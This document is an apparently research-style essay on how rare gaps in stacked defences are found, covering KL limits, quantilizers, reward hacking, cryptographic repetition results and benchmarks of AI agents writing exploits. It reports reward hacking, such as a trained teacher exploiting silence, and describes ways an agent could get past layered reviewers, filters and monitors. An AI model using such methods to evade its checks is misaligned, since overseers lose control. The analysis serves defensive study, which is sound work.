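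The difference arises because best-of-n and quantilizing limit the ratio of each action's new probability to its original one, whereas a KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of that ratio. Under a KL limit, a policy can therefore make a few actions enormously more likely if it barely changes the rest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-n on the Rényi divergences, a family that puts more weight on the largest ratios as the order increases. As the order goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts and the bound tends to ln n, which again means that no answer becomes more than n times as likely.

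Occasional misbehavior requires particularly little KL divergence. To land in the one-in-a-million gap 1% of the time, an aiming policy needs only 0.08 nats, while best-of-n would need about 10,000 samples, for which the formula gives 8.2 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses an approximation for such cases, in which a policy that copies the base except for choosing one rare action a fraction α of the time has a KL divergence of about α ln(α/q), where q is now that action's base probability.

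They proved that this can make a KL penalty fail completely if errors in the reward function are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, but are no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works. The two open-source reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

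One of their examples also shows how rarity can limit an optimizer's gains. They searched for a string of text that a reward model would score highly, and found one whose probability under the language model had a natural logarithm of about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and hardly raise the average reward. The string is about as rare as the joint gap of 290 independent 1% layers. But a gap includes every string that would work, so its total probability could be far larger than that of this one string.

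Some process must also produce an aiming policy, since such a policy already favors the gap in some way. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-KL policies are only one of many families that score highly, and that training may arrive at others. A KL limit therefore allows a policy that exploits the gap, but whether the agent ever adopts one depends on how it searches.

### What base distribution does a real agent have?

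All of these bounds depend on e, which depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Taylor's suggestion of human actions is sensible, because people seldom cause catastrophes while doing routine jobs, but nobody has that distribution in a usable form. The nearest substitute is a language model trained to predict what people write, which may produce rare behavior much more often than people do.

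Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined this problem in theory and in an experiment. Suppose an ideal imitator has watched people for years and then something unprecedented happens. One hypothesis is that people will go on as before, and another is that they will start maximizing some simple reward regardless of the consequences. The data can't rule out the second hypothesis, because the event has never happened before, so the imitator must give it some probability. An agent trained for reward within a KL limit can use up its allowance in a single switch to the second behavior, then add almost no further divergence. The simpler the event and the reward are to describe, the smaller the allowance it needs. More data about people helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, which happens extremely slowly.

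The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run. In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base model and a student in a chat. A second agent, the teacher, earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of the usual penalty on each token (a word or part of a word), because they couldn't find a penalty that restrained it and still let it learn. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the teacher repeatedly collected the reward for a neutral reply. With 10 nats, it did this part of the time.

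In both cases the agent used most of its budget near the start, to begin the silence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is just enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. The harm here was only a rude teacher, but a stack whose e looks tiny for human behavior could have a much larger e for a model of human behavior.

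They propose a more cautious base that would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. The agent would ask a person for help when those hypotheses disagree too much. With high probability, an agent within K nats of this base is also within K nats of the person it learned from. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this base.

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, left out the KL penalty because a model learning to reason at length moves far anyway. It rewards correct final answers, which leaves less room for exploitation than a learned reward does. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among large models trained without the penalty,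 and Kimi K2 among those that kept it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because the model still pursues the same wrong target, over a smaller range of behavior.

Training can also do part of the search in advance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews findings that base models solve about as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions, given enough attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly raises the likelihood of solutions the base model could already produce, though researchers still disagree. If this is right, an action that the base model would try once in ten thousand attempts may be the trained model's first choice. Measuring e on the base model would then reveal very little about the agent that a company deploys.

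Measuring e on the deployed agent is better but takes many samples. To show with 95% confidence that e is below one in a million, testers would need about three million random draws with no hits. They would also have to recognize every harmful action that got through. The result would hold only for that version of the agent on that kind of task.

### What it costs to optimize less

Any of these limits could be tightened until even a modest stack is safe, but they apply to every rare action, including the good ones. If the base distribution would produce a plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses it at most 0.1% of the time, whether the plan is brilliant or catastrophic. People want capable AI partly because it can find plans that humans would hardly ever think of.

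In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider quantilizers along with satisficers, which take the first action that is good enough. They expect a significant loss of performance because both designs limit all of an agent's planning and execution, and they conclude that neither is likely to improve safety enough to justify that loss. They support this with an argument but no measurements.

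Some restraint can improve results when the reward is faulty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, so an agent that stops near the peak gives up no true quality. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for much more capable agents. In their model, an agent that fully optimizes a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. For some goal and some penalty strength, an agent that instead maximizes the goal minus a KL penalty does better than an agent that knows nothing. The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find either one, and Marklund and colleagues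 accept that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits how much good it can do.

The useful range can be narrow, as an experiment with robot-control models suggests. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that choose among 75 candidate actions using predicted scores for safety and success. Always taking the top score favors candidates whose scores are too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised safe completions, at some settings, to 8 or 9 percentage points above the 43.8% achieved without selection. Spreading it too widely lost most of that gain. No setting was best on both safety measures for every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

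DeepMind's judgment seems right for extreme cases, where q would have to be large enough to rule out most of what makes an agent useful, but it is less convincing for milder limits, which nobody has tested properly on leading models. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about shortening the period over which training rewards an agent. An overseer approves or rejects each step, and the agent gets no reward for a trick that benefits it only several steps later. In tests on language-model agents, this prevented reward hacking that took more than one step, though a naive version could leave an agent unable to plan far ahead.

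## When rare gaps are still easy to find

Most real searchers learn more than a blind one. They can read the rules, see which rule stopped them, or reuse part of an earlier attempt, so even an extremely rare gap may take hardly any effort to find. The second step of the argument, that rarer gaps take more effort to find, therefore holds only under certain conditions. Cryptographers have worked out several of these conditions exactly.

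### Three thousand prohibitions and a fast search

The random 3-SAT problem, a standard test for search programs, shows that a gap can be very rare and still easy to find. It has a set of variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause forbids one combination of values for three variables picked at random, such as variable 12 true, variable 40 false and variable 733 true. An assignment gives every variable a value. Three variables have eight possible combinations, so each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments. If we treat each clause as a constraint, its pass rate is 7/8, and the joint gap is the set of assignments that satisfy every clause.

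With 1,000 variables and 3,000 clauses, a random assignment satisfies every clause with probability (7/8)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Eighty-seven independent layers with 1% pass rates would be equally strict. Random guessing would almost certainly never find a satisfying assignment, but an ordinary laptop usually finds one in well under a second.

WalkSAT is one program that does this. It starts from a random assignment, which violates about 375 of the 3,000 clauses, then picks a violated clause and flips one of its three variables. The flip always repairs that clause, but it can break clauses that only this variable was satisfying. Each variable appears in nine clauses on average, and an early flip breaks about 1.1 of them. If the program compares the three variables and flips the one that breaks the fewest clauses, it breaks about 0.3 and repairs about two. The number of violated clauses therefore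 falls quickly, and a few random flips get the program out of dead ends.

WalkSAT can do this because it can read the clauses. If the same formula sat on a server that accepted an assignment and replied only yes or no, the searcher would have to guess blindly, with a 10⁻¹⁷⁴ chance of success per try. Adapting to the replies wouldn't help, since every reply before the first success is the same. The search would be practically impossible, even though the formula and its gap haven't changed.

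Adding clauses eventually makes the search hard even for someone who can read them. A large random formula almost always has a satisfying assignment if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never has one above that. Mathematicians have proved that simple algorithms work up to about 3.5 clauses per variable. In experiments, well-tuned local search works up to about 4.2 clauses per variable, in time roughly proportional to the number of variables. Closer to the threshold, the remaining solutions lie in small clusters far apart, and local search gets stuck at assignments that violate only a few clauses. Known methods generally need time there that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

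The table gives figures for 1,000 variables.

| Clauses | Chance that a random assignment passes | Average number of solutions | Result of a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 10¹²⁷ | Finds a solution almost at once |
| 4,200 | 10⁻²⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁷ | Usually still finds one |
| 4,260 | 10⁻²⁴⁷ | 10⁵⁴ | Far slower, and many formulas have no solution |
| 5,000 | 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 10¹¹ | Nothing to find in almost every formula |

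The averages near the bottom of the third column are misleading. With 5,000 clauses, nearly all formulas have no solutions, but a tiny share have so many that they keep the average up.

If rules for an agent behaved like random clauses, a company that banned loopholes as they turned up would find that most of its bans did little to slow the search for another. Going from 3,000 clauses to 4,200 makes the gap 10⁷⁰ times rarer but slows the search by only a modest factor. The next 70 clauses slow it far more. Titotal supposed that each loophole is harder to use than the last, but here each is only slightly harder until the list is nearly complete.

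A list that complete could also block ordinary work, which has to pass the same rules. A company can avoid this by giving the agent an approved way to do its job. The agent then doesn't have to search for an honest route, but finding a harmful one is still hard. This is another reason to prefer Arbital's proposal to list approved strategies.

Real rules aren't random, so comparing them with random ones can make them look either harder or easier to get past than they are. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems from chip design with more than a million variables, because solvers can exploit the structure of those problems. But the same solvers can fail on a formula with a few thousand variables if it encodes a strong cipher. So you can't tell how hard a stack is to get past from its number of rules, or even from its pass rate.

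### Layers that report separately

A searcher can find a rare gap without reading the rules if rejections reveal enough about which layers an attempt failed. Suppose an attempt has three parts, and each of three layers checks a different part and passes it 1% of the time. If the searcher learns only whether the whole attempt passed, it needs a million tries on average. If it learns which layer rejected the attempt, it can vary the first part until the first layer accepts it, then keep that part and work on the next. Each layer takes 100 tries on average, for a total of 300. If all three layers return a result on every attempt, the searcher can work on all the parts at once and needs only about 180.

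If a try passes layer i with probability pᵢ, a search that solves one layer at a time takes an average of 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ tries. A search that learns only whether all the layers passed takes the product of those terms. A fourth layer with a 1% pass rate adds 100 tries to the first search and multiplies the total for the second by 100.

Wi-Fi Protected Setup, introduced in 2007 to make it easier to connect devices to a home router, had this weakness. A device could get the network's settings by supplying the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are ten million possible PINs. But Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, pointed out that the protocol checks the PIN in two halves. The error comes later in the exchange if the first half is right, so an attacker can find each half separately. The first half takes at most 10,000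 tries. The second half has three unknown digits, which take at most 1,000 more, so 11,000 tries are enough. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) gives the same figure and lists nine affected brands.

At 1.3 seconds per try, Viehböck's program could go through all 11,000 possibilities in less than four hours. Trying ten million would have taken 150 days. In his sample run, it worked upward from zero and reached the right PIN after about 2,300 tries. The router then sent it the network's 61-character password, which was too long to guess.

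Some routers temporarily locked the PIN function after repeated failures. Viehböck calculated that with a one-hour lock after every ten failures, the attack would take at most 46 days. He cautioned that a determined attacker might still succeed, because routers typically run for months. If the protocol had checked the PIN as a whole, the attack would have taken 114 years with the same lock.

Technicolor, one of the manufacturers, told CERT that it would lock the function after ten failures until the owner reset it. An attacker with ten tries has about a 5.5 in a million chance of finding the PIN, compared with one in a million if the PIN were checked as a whole. Splitting the check hardly matters when the searcher has too few tries to be likely to find even the first half.

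### Keeping what already works

Knowing which layer rejected an attempt is useful only if the searcher can change one part without breaking the others. Let s be the chance that a modified candidate still passes a given earlier layer. If each new layer has a 1% pass rate, the outcomes are independent, and the searcher can always return to its best candidate so far, then the first layer takes 100 tries on average, the second 100/s, and the third 100/s².

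| Chance s of still passing an earlier layer | Three 1% layers | Six 1% layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 tries | 600 tries |
| 50% | 700 | 6,300 |
| 10% | 11,100 | 11 million |
| 1% | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

In the last row, modifying a good candidate is no better than drawing a new one, so the search takes as much work as blind search. With s at 50%, each additional layer eventually only doubles the work, so it is worth one bit instead of 6.6. For real layers, s depends on what they check. An email that gets past a keyword filter will probably still get past it if its tone changes, but changing a computer program can easily break tests the program used to pass.

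When the tries needed to get through each layer are added together, the strongest layer accounts for nearly all of the total. For example, two layers that each let through 1% of attempts and a third that lets through one in a million take about 1,000,200 tries together, so improving the two weak layers would waste money. OscarD's preference for one very secure layer makes sense in this case. When the tries are multiplied instead, a cheap weak layer can be worth buying.

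A designer can often make the number of attempts needed for each layer multiply again, rather than add, by running every layer on every attempt and returning one refusal with no reason. The refusals also need to take the same time, since a quick one suggests that the first layer rejected the attempt. But honest users then don't learn what to correct. If an agent's transfer fails because it lacks the finance department's approval, the company probably wants the agent to know that.

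### Solving several puzzles at once

Independent layers are enough for the product rule to hold against blind searchers, because they have no strategy. A searcher that reasons might find a trick that defeats several independent layers together, even one that nobody has thought of. To rule this out, cryptographers assume that no efficient program can solve a certain kind of puzzle with probability above ε, and ask how often any efficient program could solve n such puzzles at once. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the puzzle's size.

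*Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* (Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, 2005) proved that if no efficient program can solve one puzzle with probability greater than ε, none can solve n of them together with probability greater than εⁿ, apart from a negligible error. The puzzles must be independent, and whoever generates a puzzle must be able to check answers to it, though the solver need not be able to. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, fit this description because the program that draws the letters has the answer. If no efficient program can read one CAPTCHA more than 10% of the time, none can read three together more than about 0.1% of the time.

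The proof turns a program that is too good at several puzzles into one that is too good at a single puzzle. Suppose a program is given two CAPTCHAs and solves both 4% of the time, instead of the expected 1%. There are two cases.

- For some particular first CAPTCHA, the program solves the second at least 20% of the time. We can then always use that CAPTCHA as the first and put the one we want to solve second.
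- No such CAPTCHA exists, so the program solves the second less than 20% of the time. Since it solves both 4% of the time, it must get the first right in more than a fifth of the cases where it gets the second right. We put the CAPTCHA we want to solve first, generate the second ourselves, and repeat with new second ones until the program gets ours right. Then we use its answer to the first.

In either case, we can solve a single CAPTCHA about 20% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that 10% is the limit. The second case works only because we can recognize a correct answer to a puzzle we generated.

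If a program solves n puzzles with probability δⁿ, the construction in the proof may have to run it about 1/δ²ⁿ⁻¹ times, and other factors add more computation. For three puzzles and δ = 1%, that is ten billion runs. The theorem therefore guarantees a one-in-a-million success rate only if a single puzzle would resist an attacker with at least ten billion times as much computing power. An attacker may not be able to exploit this difference, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

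*Semi-Quantum Money* (Radian and Sattath, 2020) describes banknotes made of quantum states that a bank can verify with an ordinary computer. A forger has at most about a 50% chance of passing two tests on one component. By the theorem of Canetti and colleagues, the chance of passing both tests on each of 30 components is at most about one in a billion.

Repetition also makes legitimate users fail more often. A person who reads each CAPTCHA correctly 90% of the time gets ten out of ten only 35% of the time. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* proves that a lower pass mark can solve this problem. If seven correct answers out of ten are enough, the person passes 99% of the time, while a program that reads each CAPTCHA correctly 10% of the time passes about nine times in a million. Holenstein and Schoenebeck (2018), in *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles*, extend the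 result to any rule under which solving an extra puzzle never hurts. Filters that block ordinary requests by mistake raise the same problem, because ten independent filters that each block 10% of ordinary requests let only 35% through.

### Repetition that adds nothing

In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor found exceptions to cryptographers' long-held assumption that repeating a test makes cheating harder. In the protocols they studied, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by exchanging messages with it. The protocol's error is the probability that a cheating prover with limited computing power succeeds. In parallel repetition, the prover interacts with several copies of the verifier at the same time and has to convince all of them.

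Haitner (2009) uses safes to illustrate the problem. The verifier locks a random bit (0 or 1) in a safe and gives it to the prover, who must hand over a different safe containing the same bit. The verifier then opens its safe, and the prover opens the second one. An honest prover has a key that lets it look inside the verifier's safe, but a cheating prover has to guess the bit and succeeds half the time.

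When the cheat faces two verifiers, it gives each one's safe to the other, like a beginner who plays two chess masters by relaying their moves between them. When the verifiers open their own safes, the cheat learns how to open the ones it passed on. Both verifiers accept whenever their two bits match, which is half the time, although two independent guesses would both be right only a quarter of the time. The verifiers chose their bits independently, so a designer has no correlation between them to discover.

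The trick extends to k verifiers if each asks for k − 1 safes whose bits add up to its own, counting only whether the sum is odd or even. But this protocol is built for a particular k, and running more than k copies might still reduce the error. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2007) gives a single eight-round protocol for which adding copies never brings the error below 1/17. A cheat succeeds against one copy with probability at most about 3/4, but can beat all the copies at once with probability above 1/17, for any polynomial number of copies. If the probabilities multiplied, ten copies would be enough to get below 1/17. The result assumes that standard kinds of encryption and hash functions are secure against somewhat stronger attackers than usual.

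They also give a simpler protocol in which ten simultaneous checks give less protection than one. The verifier sends an encrypted random bit, and the prover must name the bit. Before it answers, the prover may send one other encrypted bit, which the verifier decrypts for it. A cheating prover passes one copy half the time, and passes ten copies in a row once in 1,024 times. But if it faces all ten at once, it can send each verifier the next one's challenge to decrypt, so it learns every bit and passes almost every time.

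Running checks one after another solves the problem in the repeated protocol, but it was part of the weakness in the Wi-Fi PIN. Once the attacker had the first half of the PIN right, they could keep it and retry only the second half. In the repeated protocol, one failure ends the whole attempt, and the next attempt has new random bits.

Canetti and colleagues adapt the safes to show why their theorem needs checkable answers. They leave out the final steps, in which the verifier and the prover open the safes, so the safes themselves are the answer. A solver facing n of these puzzles can answer each with the safes from all the others. Every answer is right if the n bits have an even sum, which happens half the time, so solving all n puzzles is no harder than solving one. But nobody can efficiently tell when the answers are right, because the safes are never opened. The theorem's proof therefore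 fails at the step that checks answers to puzzles we generated ourselves.

Parallel repetition does work for some kinds of protocol. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) lists two: protocols with at most three messages, and those in which the verifier sends only the results of its own coin flips. The safes protocol fits neither description because it has four messages and its verifier hides a random bit and reveals it later.

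The first proof for three-message protocols gave a very weak guarantee. If a cheat succeeds against a single copy 1% of the time, that proof requires about 1,800 copies to guarantee an error below one in a million, while the theorem of Canetti and colleagues requires three.

In *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, Haitner showed how to repair all other protocols. In each round of an m-round protocol, the verifier immediately accepts and stops with probability 1/m. This makes a single copy somewhat easier to cheat, but the error then falls exponentially with the number of copies. In the safes example, a verifier that has stopped doesn't open its safe, so the cheat can't use it to satisfy another verifier.

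The first guarantees for this method were too weak to be practical. For an eight-round protocol with an error of 3/4, reducing the error by another quarter took about 16,000 copies, ignoring constant factors. Berman and colleagues lowered the number of copies to about eight and showed that no proof can do much better for protocols of this kind in general.

### Why two hash functions are hardly better than one

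In the safes protocol, the cheat made one check help with another. With hash functions, a stack can lose most of its strength even when neither layer helps with the other. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, say 160 bits long, which software can use to check that a file is genuine. An attacker wants a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. Among about 2⁸⁰ random messages, two are likely to match, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday.

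A cautious designer might compute two fingerprints with different hash functions, F and G, and require both to match. Together the fingerprints have 320 bits, so finding a collision in both should take about 2¹⁶⁰ messages. *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (Joux, 2004) showed how to find one in about 2⁸⁶ steps, although cryptographers had widely believed the scheme secure if the functions were independent.

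The attack exploits the fact that most hash functions of the time processed a message one block at a time and carried forward an internal state no longer than the final fingerprint.

1. Starting from F's initial state, find two blocks that lead to the same next state. This takes about 2⁸⁰ steps.
2. From that state, find two more blocks that lead to a common state, and continue until there are 80 such pairs.
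3. Choose either block from each pair. This gives 2⁸⁰ different messages, all with the same F fingerprint, for the price of 80 collisions.
4. Compute G on these messages. With 2⁸⁰ of them, two are likely to have the same G fingerprint as well.

The second function multiplies the attacker's work by about 81, when the designer was hoping for a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. Joux estimates that finding a simultaneous collision in q functions of this kind with n-bit outputs takes around nᑫ⁻¹ × 2ⁿᐟ² work, so each 160-bit function after the first adds around seven bits of work instead of 80. Finding a message that matches two given fingerprints is also hardly more difficult than matching one.

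The attack works even if G is a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are random and independent of F, so no test for correlated failures would have detected a problem. In terms of the table above, s is 100%, because the attacker can vary its messages freely against G without losing the match on F.

Joux found that several existing designs resist the attack. The designers of the hash function RIPEMD had sketched a longer version with two parallel chains that swap part of their contents after every round. An attacker can't finish with one chain and then work on the other, because every change affects both. Some other designs carry forward an internal state larger than the fingerprint they output, so finding the collisions in the first step takes much more computation.

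The second function still helps if someone finds a serious flaw in F, because the attacker also has to break G. A collision in the pair has to be a collision in each function, so the pair is never weaker than its stronger member. Joux advises assuming no more security than this.

### How far rules for agents meet the conditions

The puzzle theorem assumes that the searcher faces new random puzzles on each attempt. A rule such as the ban on deleting customer data is the same every time, so an action that gets past it once will do so again until somebody changes the rule. Other copies of the agent can use the action too. The pass rate of a fixed rule under random attempts is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent that remembers what worked will get past it.

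One-time approval codes come much closer to the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a transfer needs a six-digit code from finance and another from security, and the system issues new codes after each attempt. The agent then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing both on each attempt. Learning which code was wrong doesn't help, because the system replaces the correct one too. If the codes stay the same and the system checks them separately, the agent needs at most two million tries. Neither figure applies if the agent can read the codes in someone's inbox.

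Automated filters satisfy the condition about checking answers, at least for whether an attempt passes, because the company can run the filter on as many test cases as it likes. It is often much harder to check whether an action that passed was harmful, and the theorem may not apply to that question.

Reviewers that converse with the agent are more like the protocols where repetition failed. Suppose one AI reviewer checks spending, another checks security, and both answer questions about pending requests. An agent could ask the first to help write a justification that will satisfy the second, much as the cheat had one verifier decrypt another's challenge. The company could limit each reviewer to a verdict on the request it is reviewing, and record the agent's questions. Haitner's repair is less attractive here because few companies would accept a reviewer that approves some requests at random.

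Joux's attack probably has a counterpart here too. If a filter can't parse some language or encoding, an agent can put any content into that form and vary it freely to get past the next layer. Combining the two layers may then add little protection, even if they fail on unrelated inputs. A defense like RIPEMD's would judge the whole action in one place, so that a change meant to satisfy one requirement might violate another. This is easier to arrange for a plan the agent submits in advance than for filters from different suppliers.

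An agent also has to know most of its rules to follow them, so it can search for gaps the way WalkSAT does, without submitting anything. A company can publish the rules but keep the details of its monitors secret, which leaves the agent uncertain about part of the stack. How long it stays uncertain depends on how well it can guess what the monitors check for.

All the positive results assume a layer that the searcher in question usually fails to get past. If an agent solves a puzzle 10% of the time within its budget, its chance of solving ten such puzzles is one in ten billion. A better model that solves each puzzle 99% of the time solves all ten about 90% of the time. The theorem holds in both cases. An agent that can check its own answers and has no deadline can work on the puzzles one by one, so ten take about ten times as long as one.

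## What stacked defences have cost the AI systems tested against them

How hard a stack of defenses is to get past depends on what the searcher can do, so researchers have to measure it. They can now do this for the defenses built into ordinary software because AI agents have become good enough to write exploits, which are working attacks that turn a flaw in a program into control over it. Researchers can run the same agent against the same flaw with the program's defenses off and then on.

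### The same flaws with defenses off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It used 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to write an exploit that ran unauthorised code. As proof, it had to retrieve a secret string that only such code could read, and an AI judge checked that it had used the intended flaw.

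The researchers first ran every task with the standard defenses off, then turned the defenses on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Each group of targets had two defenses. One was always address randomization, which places code or data at unpredictable locations in memory. The other varied by group. Ordinary programs had a check for overwritten memory, V8 had a sandbox around its objects, and the Linux kernel had a limit on what ordinary users can request from it.

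| Model | Exploits with defenses off | Exploits with defenses on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The defenses made exploits 18 times rarer (4.2 bits) for GPT-5.4, nearly six times rarer (2.5 bits) for GPT-5.5, and three and a half times rarer (1.8 bits) for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. The real difference between the models is probably larger, because the stronger models solved some harder tasks that the weaker models never got to retry.

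The bottom four models had only 38 exploits between them, so the fact that none survived is weak evidence that these models were worse than GPT-5.4 at getting past the defenses. If each exploit had the same 6% chance of surviving as GPT-5.4's, all 38 would still fail about 11% of the time. The results do show that the four models were much worse than Mythos Preview.

Which defenses are strongest also depends on the attacker. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits but only 3 of its 12 kernel exploits, while GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27 on V8 and 8 of 22 on the kernel. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the stack that best stopped one model may not best stop the next.

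Some of the drop isn't due to the defences. Each model had one attempt per task, and an exploit that works once may fail the second time even if nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues don't report re-running the solved tasks with the defences off, which would have shown how often this happens. With the defences on, they re-ran only the solved tasks, so they would have missed any task that a model failed at first but could have solved on a second try. Because of the time limit, an exploit that would have taken three hours also counts as a failure, so the table doesn't show whether the defences prevented an exploit or only delayed it.

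Real attackers can also use any flaw they like. With the defenses off, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, through flaws the researchers hadn't given them. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it treated the intended flaw as unusable and looked for a new one, much like Arbital's AI moving on to the nearest plan that nobody had forbidden.

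In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. The agents didn't have to find the flaw, they could reset the target whenever they wanted, and no defender was watching for failed attempts. The V8 targets also lacked the rest of the browser, which has its own defences.

### A rough price per exploit

Wang and colleagues report what the attempts cost with the defenses off, which allows an estimate of what the defenses add. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or $31,000 for all 898, and produced 120 exploits at about $260 each. If attempts cost the same with the defenses on, and GPT-5.5 still failed every task it had failed with them off, the same $31,000 would produce 21 exploits at about $1,500 each.

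GPT-5.4 cost less per task than its successor, at about $25, but more per exploit. On the same assumptions, the defenses raised the price of an exploit with GPT-5.4 from about $420 to $7,600. That is an increase of roughly $7,000, compared with about $1,200 for its successor. The study gives no costs for Mythos Preview.

These are averages over a whole set of flaws, so they apply to an attacker who will accept any system they can break into. Someone who needs to get into one particular system may fail however much they spend, because the model can't exploit that system's flaw with the defenses on.

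ExploitGym lets researchers switch on each defense separately, but Wang and colleagues report results only with all of them off or all of them on. We therefore can't tell how much harder each defense made the agents' work, or whether the second defense multiplied the difficulty or only added to it. One of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits suggests that one defense could sometimes stop an attack even if another failed. The exploit took eight steps, and when the researchers turned the defenses back on, randomization and sandboxing each blocked a different part of it.

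Safety filters, another kind of layer, stopped GPT-5.5 completely. These filters normally block requests for help with hacking, but OpenAI had switched them off for the main tests. When the researchers turned them back on, the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had used a single tool, and the agent made no progress toward an exploit in the rest. The instructions in those runs described the goal openly, however, so the test doesn't measure how much effort it would take to get past the filters with a disguised request.

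### Which agents can use more time

In two-hour runs, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%, so Wang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and gained almost nothing in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview gained fastest in the first hour but was still adding exploits well after the second, with no clear plateau. The two-hour runs had solved 190 different tasks across all models, and the six-hour runs raised that total to 239.

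The longer runs seem to have had the defenses off, since Opus 4.6 had no successes with defenses on, so they don't show how many of its 112 lost exploits Mythos Preview could have recovered with more time. They do show that the two models stop for different reasons. Opus 4.6 runs out of useful ideas long before it runs out of time, so a defense slightly beyond its ability may stop it for good, while the same defense may only lengthen Mythos Preview's search.

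Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 because it often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Titotal's argument depends on agents giving up like this, but here the agent had no other use for the time, and its conclusion was sometimes wrong.

### Browser flaws with every defense left on

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) kept the defences on throughout. They gave agents 41 known V8 flaws, the patch for each, and 300 turns (one round of thinking plus one tool use per turn). They also split the path from a flaw to full control into 16 separately tested capabilities to see where each model got stuck.

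The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code and often crashed V8, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. It did so on a single flaw, and gained full control there only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws without such help.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 flaws across the ordinary runs and a second version of the test, in which the software prompted models not to give up early. No other model reached full control in either version. By then the public leaderboard listed one other model with two successes, both through a proprietary tool. If persistence were all the public models lacked, the prompts should have helped them more.

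Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 looks much higher in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym, where it exploited 17 of 185 flaws with the defenses on. Differences between the two tests help explain the gap. ExploitBench supplied the patch, which ExploitGym withheld, and counted the best of several runs. It also let agents submit their work as often as they liked and see which of the 16 capabilities they had demonstrated, which is the kind of partial feedback that made the Wi-Fi PIN so easy to guess.

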